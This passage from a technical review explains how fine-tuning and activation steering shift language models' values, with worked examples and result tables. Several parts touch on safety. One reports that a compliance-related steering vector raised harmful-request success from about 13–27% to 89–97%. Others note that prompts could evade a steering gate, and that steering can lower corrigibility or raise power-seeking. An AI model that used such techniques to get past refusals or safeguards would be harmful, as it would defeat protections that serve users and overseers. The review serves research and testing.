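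They used SFT to train base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on one of two popular datasets: WildChat, which consists of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, or Alpaca, which consists of machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral score of Llama 3 3B by 0.38. Alpaca left that score almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15.

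The datasets have the same leanings. Of the WildChat conversations related to the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral, mostly because the chatbot had refused to take a side. Of the related Alpaca examples, 67% were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach a position on immigration. *VISA* (2026) likewise reports a sharp shift in a model's values after fine-tuning on data meant to teach it facts.

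Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values and that later training on preference pairs rarely changes them. For Llama on WildChat, the shift came within the first 9% of training. That is still more than 60,000 examples, so the result gives little evidence of how small a dataset can be.

### Why many preference pairs teach little about values

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two standard collections of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They compared DPO with two other algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a separate model to score replies, then trains the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) works directly on pairs, as DPO does, but without a frozen copy of the starting model.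 It trains the model to make the preferred reply more probable than the other by a fixed margin, after adjusting for length.

Stances mostly changed little, but on some topics the change was larger than "minimal", the word Bhatia and colleagues use. Training on UltraFeedback raised support for action on climate change by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. In contrast, DPO changed no stance on immigration by more than 0.12.

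They trace this to the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. The DPO objective shows why such pairs teach little about a value. Suppose that each answer $y$ takes one stance $s$. The probability of the answer is then the probability of taking that stance multiplied by the probability of this particular wording, given the stance:

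$$\pi(y) = \pi(s)\,\pi(y \mid s).$$

Putting this into the DPO margin given earlier splits it into two parts:

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(s_+)}{\pi_0(s_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(s_-)}{\pi_0(s_-)}\right] + \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid s_+)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid s_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid s_-)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid s_-)}\right].$$

If both answers take the same stance, the first bracket is zero, however probable the model makes that stance. Only the wording can then increase the margin. In the earlier loan dispute, for example, two replies might both advise the writer to keep their savings, one politely and one rudely. Training on that pair teaches politeness. To teach the model anything direct about security and care, one of the replies has to advise lending the money. (A change in wording can still affect the stance indirectly, because the same weights produce both.)

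The SFT loss for a single answer is $-\log\pi(s) - \log\pi(y \mid s)$. Neither term cancels, so every example makes its own stance more probable, whether or not anyone intended that. This explains how SFT on WildChat could change a model's stances when tens of thousands of preference pairs hardly did.

Bhatia and colleagues then made pairs whose answers do differ in stance. For 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, they had Qwen2.5 72B write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat, first for training that favoured support, then for training that favoured opposition.

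| Algorithm | Immigration | Abortion | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 / +0.08 | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.05 / +0.04 |
| DPO | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.44 / +0.57 |
| SimPO | +0.15 / +0.02 | +0.43 / 0.00 | +0.24 / +0.02 |

With DPO, fewer than a sixth as many pairs as in UltraFeedback produced shifts several times as large. This is the study's most useful result for changing a value with little data, because it shows that how much the two answers in a pair differ in the value can matter far more than the number of pairs. Arora and colleagues apply the same idea to existing data by training on subsets chosen for one value.

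The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and SimPO's to the fixed margin, since training changes the model little once the preferred answer is far enough ahead. But they also trained DPO with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 20 times higher than for the other two. These settings follow common practice for each method, but they make it unclear how much of DPO's larger effect comes from the algorithm. The ranking also differs between starting models. In another one they tested, PPO raised opposition to climate action by 0.42 and DPO by only 0.11.

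They also argue that DPO strengthens stances a model already leans towards and moves it only partway towards others. Qwen3 4B fits this on immigration, where support rose by 0.56 in one run and opposition by 0.16 in the other. Llama doesn't fit it on abortion or climate action, where training for opposition had the larger effect. It is also puzzling that they report larger shifts with a larger $\beta$, which normally keeps a model closer to its starting point.

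All of these tests are close to the training. The questions are new, but the topics are the same, and the position is often explicit in the training answers. The experiment therefore shows that contrasting pairs can change what a model says about immigration, but not whether they would change how it handles, for example, a visa application.

### Thirty people in a robbery game

The datasets described so far contain text that people or models wrote, or preferences they stated. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, instead used records of how 929 US adults played a game for money. Each player is a robber who can raid one of two beaches or give up. A queen announces, perhaps falsely, where she has installed new security. The player states how likely the security is to be at the first beach, the second or both, and then decides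 what to do.

Players should usually avoid attacking a beach they think is well guarded. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how often players attacked the beach they had rated most likely to be secured. People did so 24.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which played in each participant's place using a description of them, did so almost every time.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small samples of the human data. The game had eight versions, which differed in the queen's announcement and in how much she valued each beach. Training on a quarter of the players of one version, about 30 people, cut the model's rate by more than half. Training on a quarter of the players of all eight, about 230 people, brought it to 23.8% or 24.4%, depending on how the researchers drew the sample. Fine-tuning also made the answers more varied. The original model gave only 19 different combinations of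 beliefs in 929 games, while people gave 340 and the two models trained on a single version gave 244 and 374.

A model can match the human rate without deciding as people do. Wang and colleagues repeated the original study's regressions, which estimate how beliefs and payoffs affect decisions. Thirteen effects were statistically significant in the human data. The best fine-tuned model reproduced ten of them in the right direction and showed three that people didn't. Other versions did worse, and the researchers advise against using such models in place of human participants.

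The stated beliefs in this game are about where the guards are, so the study doesn't show that a value can be shifted. But it is relevant to a weakness of survey training, which often changed what a model said about a value without changing its verdicts to match. Here the training data contained both what people believed and what they then chose, and a few dozen records made the model's choices fit its stated beliefs much more closely. The model trained and played in the same game, though, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it would be equally consistent in a different one.

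The table lists the main results by type of data. The figures measure different things, so their sizes aren't comparable across studies.

| Study | Kind of data | Training examples | Model | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison | Written answers to questions | 80 | GPT-3 175B | Average rating for matching the written positions: 2.88 to 3.92 out of 5 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices between outcomes, with vote shares | 10,196 | Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement with the simulated assembly: 73.2% to 90.6%; utility maximisation: 36.6% to 30.0% |
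| Bhatia and colleagues | Ordinary conversations (SFT) | 255,751 | Llama 3 3B | Neutral stance on immigration: +0.38 |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Ordinary preference pairs (DPO) | 60,908 | Llama 3 3B | Stances on immigration: 0.12 at most |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Pairs with opposite stances (DPO) | 9,453 | Llama 3 3B | Preferred stance on immigration: +0.46 to +0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues | People's beliefs and choices in a game | About 30 to 230 | GPT-4.1 | Attacks on the beach rated most likely to be secured: nearly 100% to about 24% with the largest sample |

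## Adding a value direction to a model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations but not its weights. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, each activation consists of 3,584 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,584-dimensional space. The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept such as security corresponds roughly to one direction in this space. If this is right, moving the activations in that direction should make the rest of the reply express that value more strongly.

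The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition, which comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They run the model on pairs of texts that differ in the target behaviour and record the activations $h$ at one layer. For a value, the steering vector is the difference between two averages:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ on answers expressing the value}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ on answers lacking it}).$$

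While the model writes a reply, they replace each activation at that layer with

$$h' = h + a\,v,$$

where $a$ is the steering strength. A positive $a$ strengthens the behaviour, a negative one weakens it, and zero gives back the original model. The later layers process $h'$ as they would any other activation.

### A worked example

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that three pairs of replies to the loan dispute gave these values:

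| | Reply that puts security first | Reply that doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Pair 2 | (5, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Pair 3 | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | **(2, 1)** |

The steering vector is (2, 1). The three differences point in quite different directions because the replies in each pair also differ in wording and topic. Averaging cancels some of that noise.

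A new user describes a similar dispute, and the model's activation is (1, 2). Suppose, for simplicity, that the later layers compute the log-odds of telling the user to keep the money by subtracting the second number from the first. Without steering, the log-odds are −1, a probability of 27%. A strength of 1 changes the activation to (3, 3) and the probability to 50%, and a strength of 2 gives (5, 4) and 73%. A strength of −1 gives (−1, 1) and 12%.

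Steering at strength 2 causes two problems. It raises the second number from 2 to 4, even though that number works against the intended advice. In a real model, that number might represent a formal tone that happened to be more common in the security replies. The activation's length also grows from 2.2 to 6.4, so the later layers receive a much larger vector than usual.

### Choosing the contrast pairs

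Panickssery and colleagues keep the texts in a pair as similar as possible. Both contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with "A" and the other with "B". The researchers record the activations at that letter. They tested seven behaviours, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself). In Llama 2 13B Chat, steering with a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and a strength of −1 lowered it to 0.45. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, where both directions lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60 and 0.56.

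Researchers can also contrast whole answers, system prompts that encourage or suppress a trait, or the same input with and without an instruction, as *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) explains. For values, much depends on what the second text in the pair contains. Abootorabi and colleagues contrast an answer that expresses the value with a neutral one. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* instead uses an answer that expresses a competing value. A third option is a text that opposes the target value. A vector for security could therefore point away from indifference, from a rival value such as self-direction, or from recklessness, and these vectors need not have the same effect.

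A vector may also add something more general than the ethical framework it is named after. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* reports that, across eleven models and six moral systems, vectors made to separate one ethical framework from another could replace each other.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Steering usually works best at the middle layers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 and a steep drop around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information. Activations for the two kinds of answer began to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the model. Abootorabi and colleagues choose the layer where the two kinds of answer are easiest to tell apart, which was layer 15 in Qwen3.5 9B, instead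 of testing the effect at every layer.

The strength is harder to choose, because too much of it ruins the text. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of famous scientists, with strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of the behaviour typically peaked at a low or moderate strength, while coherence and relevance fell throughout the range. Vectors made from more examples could be used at higher strengths before the text deteriorated, at least for the one persona they describe in detail, a vegan.

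Coherence can collapse suddenly as steering strength increases. In a test on Qwen3.5 27B, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that all 313 replies were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. A likely reason, as in the worked example, is that the later layers never received such large or unusual activations in training.

These numbers can't be transferred to another experiment. Abootorabi and colleagues got their best results on Qwen3.5 9B with strengths of 15 to 20, because they first shrink each vector to length 1. The number of edited layers also varies, and the Qwen3.5 27B test edited sixteen at once. It is easier to compare experiments by dividing the length of the added vector by the length of the activation, $\lVert a v\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers fiction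 between calm and stormy passages, tested ratios from 0.05 to 0.5 and found that coherence was already declining towards the upper end. In the worked example, a strength of only 1 gives a ratio of 1, which is above that range.

Each team has its own rule for how much quality to give up:

- Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, take the highest strength that costs less than five points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.
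- *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* gives equal weight to the logical quality of the advice and the gain in the target values.
- *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the strength that produces a fixed level of coherence, so that it can compare methods at the same cost in quality.

A reported effect of steering therefore depends partly on the rule. One can also add the vector only to the first few tokens of the reply, or reduce its strength as the reply gets longer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes both schedules, among others.

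When steering makes a model's text less coherent, its answers also tend to be less accurate. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that, in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, answers with the lowest coherence rating were correct 30–35% of the time and those with the highest rating 70–90%. Hard questions could explain some of that difference, since they may make a model both less coherent and less accurate. Panickssery and colleagues tested their steering on MMLU questions reduced to two options, so guessing scores 0.5. The model's average probability for the right answer was 0.63 before steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 after it. They concluded that steering hardly affected MMLU performance, but a fall to 0.57 removes almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

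### Other ways to find or apply the vector

A difference of means describes how the model's activations differ between two kinds of text, and nothing in the calculation checks what the vector does to the output. Some methods optimise the vector for its effect instead. The one Abootorabi and colleagues call OPT starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log P_v(y_+) - \log\left(1 - P_v(y_-)\right),$$

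where $P_v$ is the probability under the steered model, $y_+$ the answer that expresses the value and $y_-$ the other answer. This resembles fine-tuning, except that it trains only the few thousand numbers in $v$. BiPO does the same with an objective like that of DPO and trains the vector to work in both directions. Any vector that produces the right answers will satisfy such an objective, whether or not it has much to do with how the model represents the value, and the optimised vectors indeed show almost none of the order of the Schwartz circle.

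Rotating an activation changes its direction without making it longer. SphericalSteer rotates the activation towards the steering vector, and *Angular Steering* (2025) also replaces addition with rotation. In the worked example, rotating (1, 2) all the way to the direction of the steering vector gives (2, 1). The probability of advising the user to keep the money is then 73%, the same as with addition at strength 2, but the activation's length stays at 2.2 instead of growing to 6.4.

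A third approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ and the offset $b$ are the same for every text. The numbers $f_i$, called features, measure how much of each direction is present, and training drives most of them to zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, whereas an ordinary direction may mix several. To steer the model, one finds the features that differ between texts with and without the value and adds their directions to the activation. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used features to control which of seven types of question a model generates, and did better than a baseline steering method on six of them. High steering strengths still reduced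 fluency. The method also needs a sparse autoencoder made for the particular model, and many models don't have one.

Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven methods on two base models. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the steered model chose the answer that expresses the target value over the alternative.

| Method | How it works | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
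| Contrastive activation addition | Adds the difference of means | +11.7 | +17.6 |
| Sparse activation steering | Adds a direction found with a sparse autoencoder | +10.0 | +19.9 |
| ODESteer | Moves the activation in many small steps | +9.7 | +6.6 |
| OPT | Optimises the vector on the answers' probabilities | +9.6 | +6.0 |
| SphericalSteer | Rotates the activation | +9.4 | +17.6 |
| BiPO | Optimises the vector on preference pairs | +8.9 | +6.3 |
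| COLD-Steer | Estimates the effect of one training step | +5.5 | +7.5 |

The plain difference of means comes first on one model and second on the other, so the more elaborate methods mostly don't justify their extra complexity here. The small differences on Qwen mean little because Abootorabi and colleagues tested on only 400 questions, a tenth of the 200 pairs for each value, so one percentage point is four questions. The gap of about ten points between the two groups of methods on Llama is harder to dismiss.

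### ConVA: controlling the context and the size of the edit

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConVA, a method for the ten basic Schwartz values. It addresses two weaknesses of ordinary steering. The vector can pick up the topic of the examples along with the value, and a fixed strength is too much for some texts and too little for others.

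They illustrate the first weakness with the value of security. When they simply asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote security and 100 that resist it, words such as "digital", "online" and "financial" were frequent only in the first group. The two groups shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. A vector made from these sentences would partly represent computers and money.

Jin and colleagues therefore generate the examples in pairs. GPT-4o writes 100 texts that express the value, in the first and third person and as statements and questions. It then rewrites each one so that the character does the opposite, keeping the setting and sentence structure. In one pair, a school principal introduces an anti-bullying programme in the first text and decides in the second that students should learn to handle conflicts themselves. With this method, 17 of the 25 most frequent words appeared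 in both groups. Three people checked 200 of the texts and judged 95% to 99% of them suitable.

Instead of subtracting averages, ConVA trains a simple classifier at each layer to tell the two groups apart. The classifier gives the probability that an activation expresses the value:

$$P(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The steering vector is $w$ divided by its length, the direction in which this probability rises fastest.

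The strength follows from two checks. A separate text classifier, the gate, first reads the user's question and estimates whether it has to do with the target value. If not, nothing happens. If so, ConVA looks at each activation and makes the smallest edit that brings its probability up to a threshold $P_0$:

$$a = \frac{\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (w \cdot h + b)}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

With a threshold of 0.95, whose log-odds are 2.94, and a $w$ of length 2, an activation with log-odds of −1 gets a strength of 3.94 / 2 = 1.97. An activation that already has a probability of 0.97 gets no edit. ConVA applies these edits at every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate, except the last five, because edits there made the text less fluent. The thresholds still need tuning. For Llama 2 7B Chat, $P_0$ ranges from 0.88 to 0.975, and the gate's threshold ranges from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6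 for achievement.

#### Success rates and fluency

The test has 100 questions for each value, such as whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal ones. GPT-4o judges whether the reply favours the option that fits the target value. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Jin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 29.6% across the ten values, with at least 97% of replies fluent for every value. Success was lower for the value "power", as it was with the other methods. On the Qwen2.5 models, ConVA outperformed the strongest alternative by an average of between 14% and 41%.

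They also had three people judge replies to 100 of the questions, ten for each value. Averaged over the three, the results were:

| Method | Reply favours the target value | Reply is fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that assigns the value to the model | 38% | 100% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 49% | 86% |
| ConVA | 83% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that the method works on such questions, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the human judges 94% of the time. But the prompt was a weak baseline, because it described the model as having a high level of the value and defined the value without including an instruction to recommend anything. Chat models often list pros and cons, and a reply that doesn't take a side counts as a failure. Some of ConVA's advantage may therefore come from making the model more decisive. Adding an instruction to choose to every method would test this.

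#### Effects on ability

Jin and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on four MMLU subjects that they consider unrelated to the ten values, though one of them is business ethics. The model scored 47.6% without steering, 45.5% with ConVA, and 27.2% with ConVA but no gate. The last score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, since MMLU questions have four options.

So the gate preserves the model's abilities mainly by switching the steering off. It doesn't protect them when a question involves both the target value and knowledge, such as whether a patient should accept a risky treatment. The steering would then be on, and the model might lose much of the knowledge it needs to answer. Jin and colleagues don't test such questions, and their fluency scores don't measure this loss because they cover only grammar.

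#### Opposing prompts

In another test, the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the target value, while ConVA steered the model towards that value. Success rates were no lower than without the prompt, and a prompt that supported the value raised them only slightly.

The formula helps explain this. When a hostile prompt lowers the activation's probability of expressing the value, ConVA makes a larger edit to bring it back up to the same threshold, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt. But these prompts were simple role-play instructions. A determined attacker might word a question so that the gate doesn't detect the value in it, and then no steering would happen.

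### Values with and without a prompt

Jin and colleagues take their vectors from texts that GPT-4o wrote. Others use the model's own replies, and Han and colleagues examine whether it matters if a prompt told the model to express the value. They collected 26,334 opening questions from real conversations and had models answer them. The system prompt was empty for the intrinsic vectors, while for the prompted vectors it told the model that it held a value such as stimulation. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value, and Han and colleagues took the difference of means separately for each condition.

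The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value partly overlap. To find out what the non-overlapping parts do, Han and colleagues removed from each vector its component along the other and steered the model with the remainder. The table shows the resulting change for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over ten values and five languages, on Schwartz's questionnaire and on free answers to the same items.

| Steering vector | Questionnaire (1 to 6) | Free answers (0 to 10) |
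|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors steer somewhat better. The advantage is clear on the questionnaire but almost disappears in free answers. Both kinds of vector also shift free answers much less, by about a tenth of the scale compared with more than a third on the questionnaire. The questionnaire figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and strength.

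Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of ten values and found that the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Prompting therefore adds largely the same thing whether the value is security or hedonism. The researchers argue that this shared component is a tendency to comply with instructions, which makes sense given how they made the vectors. When the prompt asks for a value, the replies that express it are also the ones that obey the prompt, so the difference of means mixes the value with obedience. The intrinsic vectors come from replies with no such instruction to obey.

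They tested this on harmful requests with a system prompt urging the model to comply. Adding the average difference vector raised the attack success rate on the AdvBench collection from 13.3% to 97.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% in Qwen2.5 7B. It also improved compliance with instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but not with strict formatting rules that the model couldn't follow anyway. These results are for the difference vector alone, so they don't show that steering with a prompted value vector is equally dangerous, but they give developers a reason to test refusals whenever they make a value vector with prompts.

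Intrinsic vectors produce more varied text than prompted vectors. The difference is small for the full vectors, with 36% of two-word sequences distinct under intrinsic steering and 34% under prompted steering. With the overlap removed, the figures are 40% and 20%. Replies steered towards achievement with the prompted vector often used words such as "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while those steered with the intrinsic vector more often used "work" and "project". A model that keeps naming a value will score well with a judge that looks for the value in the text, which is another reason to be cautious about the prompted vectors' higher scores.

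Han and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5 7B in the MACHIAVELLI text adventures. The power vectors increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and the benevolence vectors reduced both. Survey training to lower power had mostly failed to reduce power-seeking in these games, although it was tested on other models.

### Costs compared with fine-tuning

Steering and fine-tuning can use the same small datasets. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* made both its steering vectors and its DPO adapters from about 137 pairs per value. Steering worked with the short answers in these pairs, but DPO taught the model to reply too briefly, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand every answer before DPO training. Jin and colleagues found 100 pairs enough for all ten values. With 80, success on Qwen2.5 14B held up for hedonism and stimulation but fell by 13% to 40% for achievement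 and power.

Computing a vector is fast because it doesn't require training the model. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor, compared with ten minutes on two for fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Jin and colleagues report under 20 minutes for a vector and up to ten hours for fine-tuning, though they fine-tuned on a different dataset and went through it ten times. Searching for a good layer and strength can take longer than computing the vector. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* tried 224 combinations, each of which requires generating and judging new text.

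It is unclear whether fine-tuning or steering changes behaviour more for the same effort. In free answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuning increased five of Panickssery and colleagues' seven behaviours more than steering at strength 1 did. The exceptions were sycophancy, which fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers did not increase, and a preference for immediate rewards. However, Panickssery and colleagues didn't tune their fine-tuning settings. Jin and colleagues found fine-tuning far worse than ConVA, but the different dataset makes their comparison hard to interpret.

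A bigger obstacle is that steering requires reading and changing activations while the model runs, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't allow. For example, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* could only prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Fine-tuning is sometimes possible where steering isn't, as in the experiments that trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers and on records of the robbery game.

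Steering is easy to undo and adjust. The operator can change the vector's strength for each request, reverse its sign or switch it off. With LoRA, the operator can also scale the added matrices, remove them or combine those trained for different values. *VIAS* (2026) notes that simply summing steering vectors can cause interference. Being easy to remove is a weakness if the value is meant as a safeguard, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the vector out.

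## Steering several values at once, with and without a prompt

Requests for advice often involve more than one value. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used a model to classify 10,000 opening messages from WildChat conversations. Only 92 asked for personal advice, but values from different parts of the Schwartz circle were central to 23 of them. The workplace scenarios in *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) each involve about four of 21 organisational values, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation. Without any intervention, Qwen2.5 7B followed 86.7% of the relevant values, but followed all of them in only 60.8% of the scenarios.

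The simplest way to steer a model towards two values is to add both steering vectors, each with its own strength:

$$h' = h + a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2.$$

This gives separate control over the two values only if the vectors point in sufficiently different directions.

### Why overlapping vectors are hard to combine

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, whatever their lengths:

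$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert}.$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The fraction equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The security vector in the earlier worked example was (2, 1). Suppose the conformity vector is (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 3 / (√5 × √2) = 0.95, so any push along the conformity vector also moves the activation 95% of that distance in the security direction. Changing the two strengths changes how far the activation moves but hardly changes the direction.

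One can remove the part of the security vector that lies along the conformity vector. This leaves (0.5, −0.5), which has 32% of the original length. For a cosine similarity of $c$, the remaining share of the length is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. In a real model, much of this remainder may be noise from the example texts, and a steering strength large enough to make it useful also amplifies the noise.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, ran into this problem with Llama 2 7B Chat. Their vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems had a cosine similarity of 0.87. They also tried to make the model warmer and less sycophantic at once, which would be useful in a therapy chatbot. Steering against sycophancy alone cut sycophantic choices from 85% to 46%, but it also cut warm choices from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding the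 warmth vector raised warm choices to only 30%.

Ogasawara and colleagues try to fix this by giving each vector its own coordinate and setting it to a chosen level, instead of adding a fixed amount. Warmth then reached 43%, while sycophancy was 51.5%, the same as with plain addition. The model was still much less warm than before any steering. They suspect that some of their examples show both traits, which a change of coordinates cannot separate.

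Vectors can also fail to combine when two values conflict, because the vectors may partly cancel and adding them then has little effect. If the vectors differ greatly in length, the longest one dominates. *ORBIT* (2026) describes both problems and replaces addition with a single rotation in a space that all the target directions share. The rotation did better than the alternatives on two benchmarks and three models, but the attributes tested were not limited to values.

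### Leaving one value out of the prompt

Some of the overlap comes from how researchers choose the contrast pairs. Mittal and colleagues first had each model write one reply that upheld all the values relevant to a scenario and one that violated them all. They computed the vector for each value by averaging the difference between the two replies over the scenarios that involve it. A scenario about both integrity and confidentiality therefore contributed the same pair to both vectors. The 21 vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.91 in Mistral 7B and 0.94 in Phi-3.5 mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights. They all pointed roughly from violating the rules to complying with them.

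VIAS (value-isolating activation steering) varies one value at a time, using two prompts. One lists all the relevant values, and the other is identical except that it leaves out the target value. Mittal and colleagues keep a pair of replies only if a judge model finds that the first follows the target value, the second doesn't, and both follow at least half of the other values. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 remained for Qwen, 803 for Mistral and 753 for Phi, or between 18 and 38 per value.

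The average overlap, ignoring the sign, fell to 0.09 in Qwen, 0.10 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi. Noise may explain some of this fall, because 18 pairs per value leave a lot of noise in the vectors, and random vectors with thousands of numbers are almost perpendicular to each other. One could check this by splitting the pairs for a value in half and testing whether the two halves give similar vectors.

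The table shows the share of 800 test scenarios in which the reply followed every relevant value. The prompt contains a list of these values and a request that the model follow them.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| VIAS | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| VIAS and prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |
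| SFT with LoRA | 63.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

On Qwen and Mistral, the prompt has a larger effect than steering, and the extra gain from combining them is not statistically significant (p = 0.108 and 0.054). On Phi, the prompt alone slightly lowers compliance, but adding steering raises it 12 points above the prompt-only level. Mittal and colleagues can't explain why Phi gains so much more, and the gain disappears if they steer at a later layer. The best steering strength also depends on the prompt. For Qwen, it rose from 4 without the prompt to 24 with it, so a strength tuned without a prompt may be far too low with one.

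#### Less overlap without independent control

Mittal and colleagues tested whether each vector changes its own value by steering towards one value at a time in 16 new scenarios per value. They divided the change in compliance with the target value by the average size of the change in the others. If the values could be controlled independently, this ratio would be well above 1. It was −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. The negative ratios mean that steering Qwen and Mistral towards a value reduced compliance with it on average.

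This could have several causes. Leaving a value out of the prompt can also change how the model treats the other values, so the vector captures more than the target value. Cosine similarity compares vectors at only one layer, while the reply also depends on how later layers process them. For example, two perpendicular vectors could both make a reply more cautious. And if the vectors are mostly noise, there is no reason to expect them to control anything in particular.

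Mittal and colleagues averaged all the pairs into one vector and added it in every scenario, so the results in the table don't depend on controlling each value independently. When they combined only the vectors for the values relevant to each scenario, compliance without a prompt was lower in all three models, at 60.2%, 65.9% and 61.6%, though this version also weighted the vectors differently. Despite its name, VIAS therefore works best as a general push towards covering more values.

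The published examples suggest that this evaluation measures whether a reply mentions every value on a list more than which value the model puts first when they conflict. The judge labels each value as followed, violated or not addressed, and only "followed" counts as success. Steering combined with the prompt recovered innovation more often than any other value. In one scenario, an employee asks how to access customer data without detection. The replies with and without steering both refuse, but the steered one also suggests improving the workflow, so the judge counts it as following innovation.

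The labels are also uncertain. Two people labelled 248 combinations of reply and value and agreed on 76.6% of them, which gives a kappa of only 0.25 because most labels were "complies". The judge's kappa with each person was somewhat higher, at 0.40 and 0.43. A second judge model was stricter, finding full compliance in 44.8% of the unmodified Qwen model's replies, compared with the first judge's 60.8%. Nine comparisons that Mittal and colleagues rechecked with the second judge kept their direction, including those between the prompt alone and the prompt with steering. But when they steered Qwen at a strength of 32 instead of 24, the judges disagreed on whether the prompt alone or the prompt with steering did better. Changing one label out of four is also enough to change the result for a scenario. The gains of two or three points on Qwen and Mistral are therefore too small to rely on.

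### Fitting advice to a person's values

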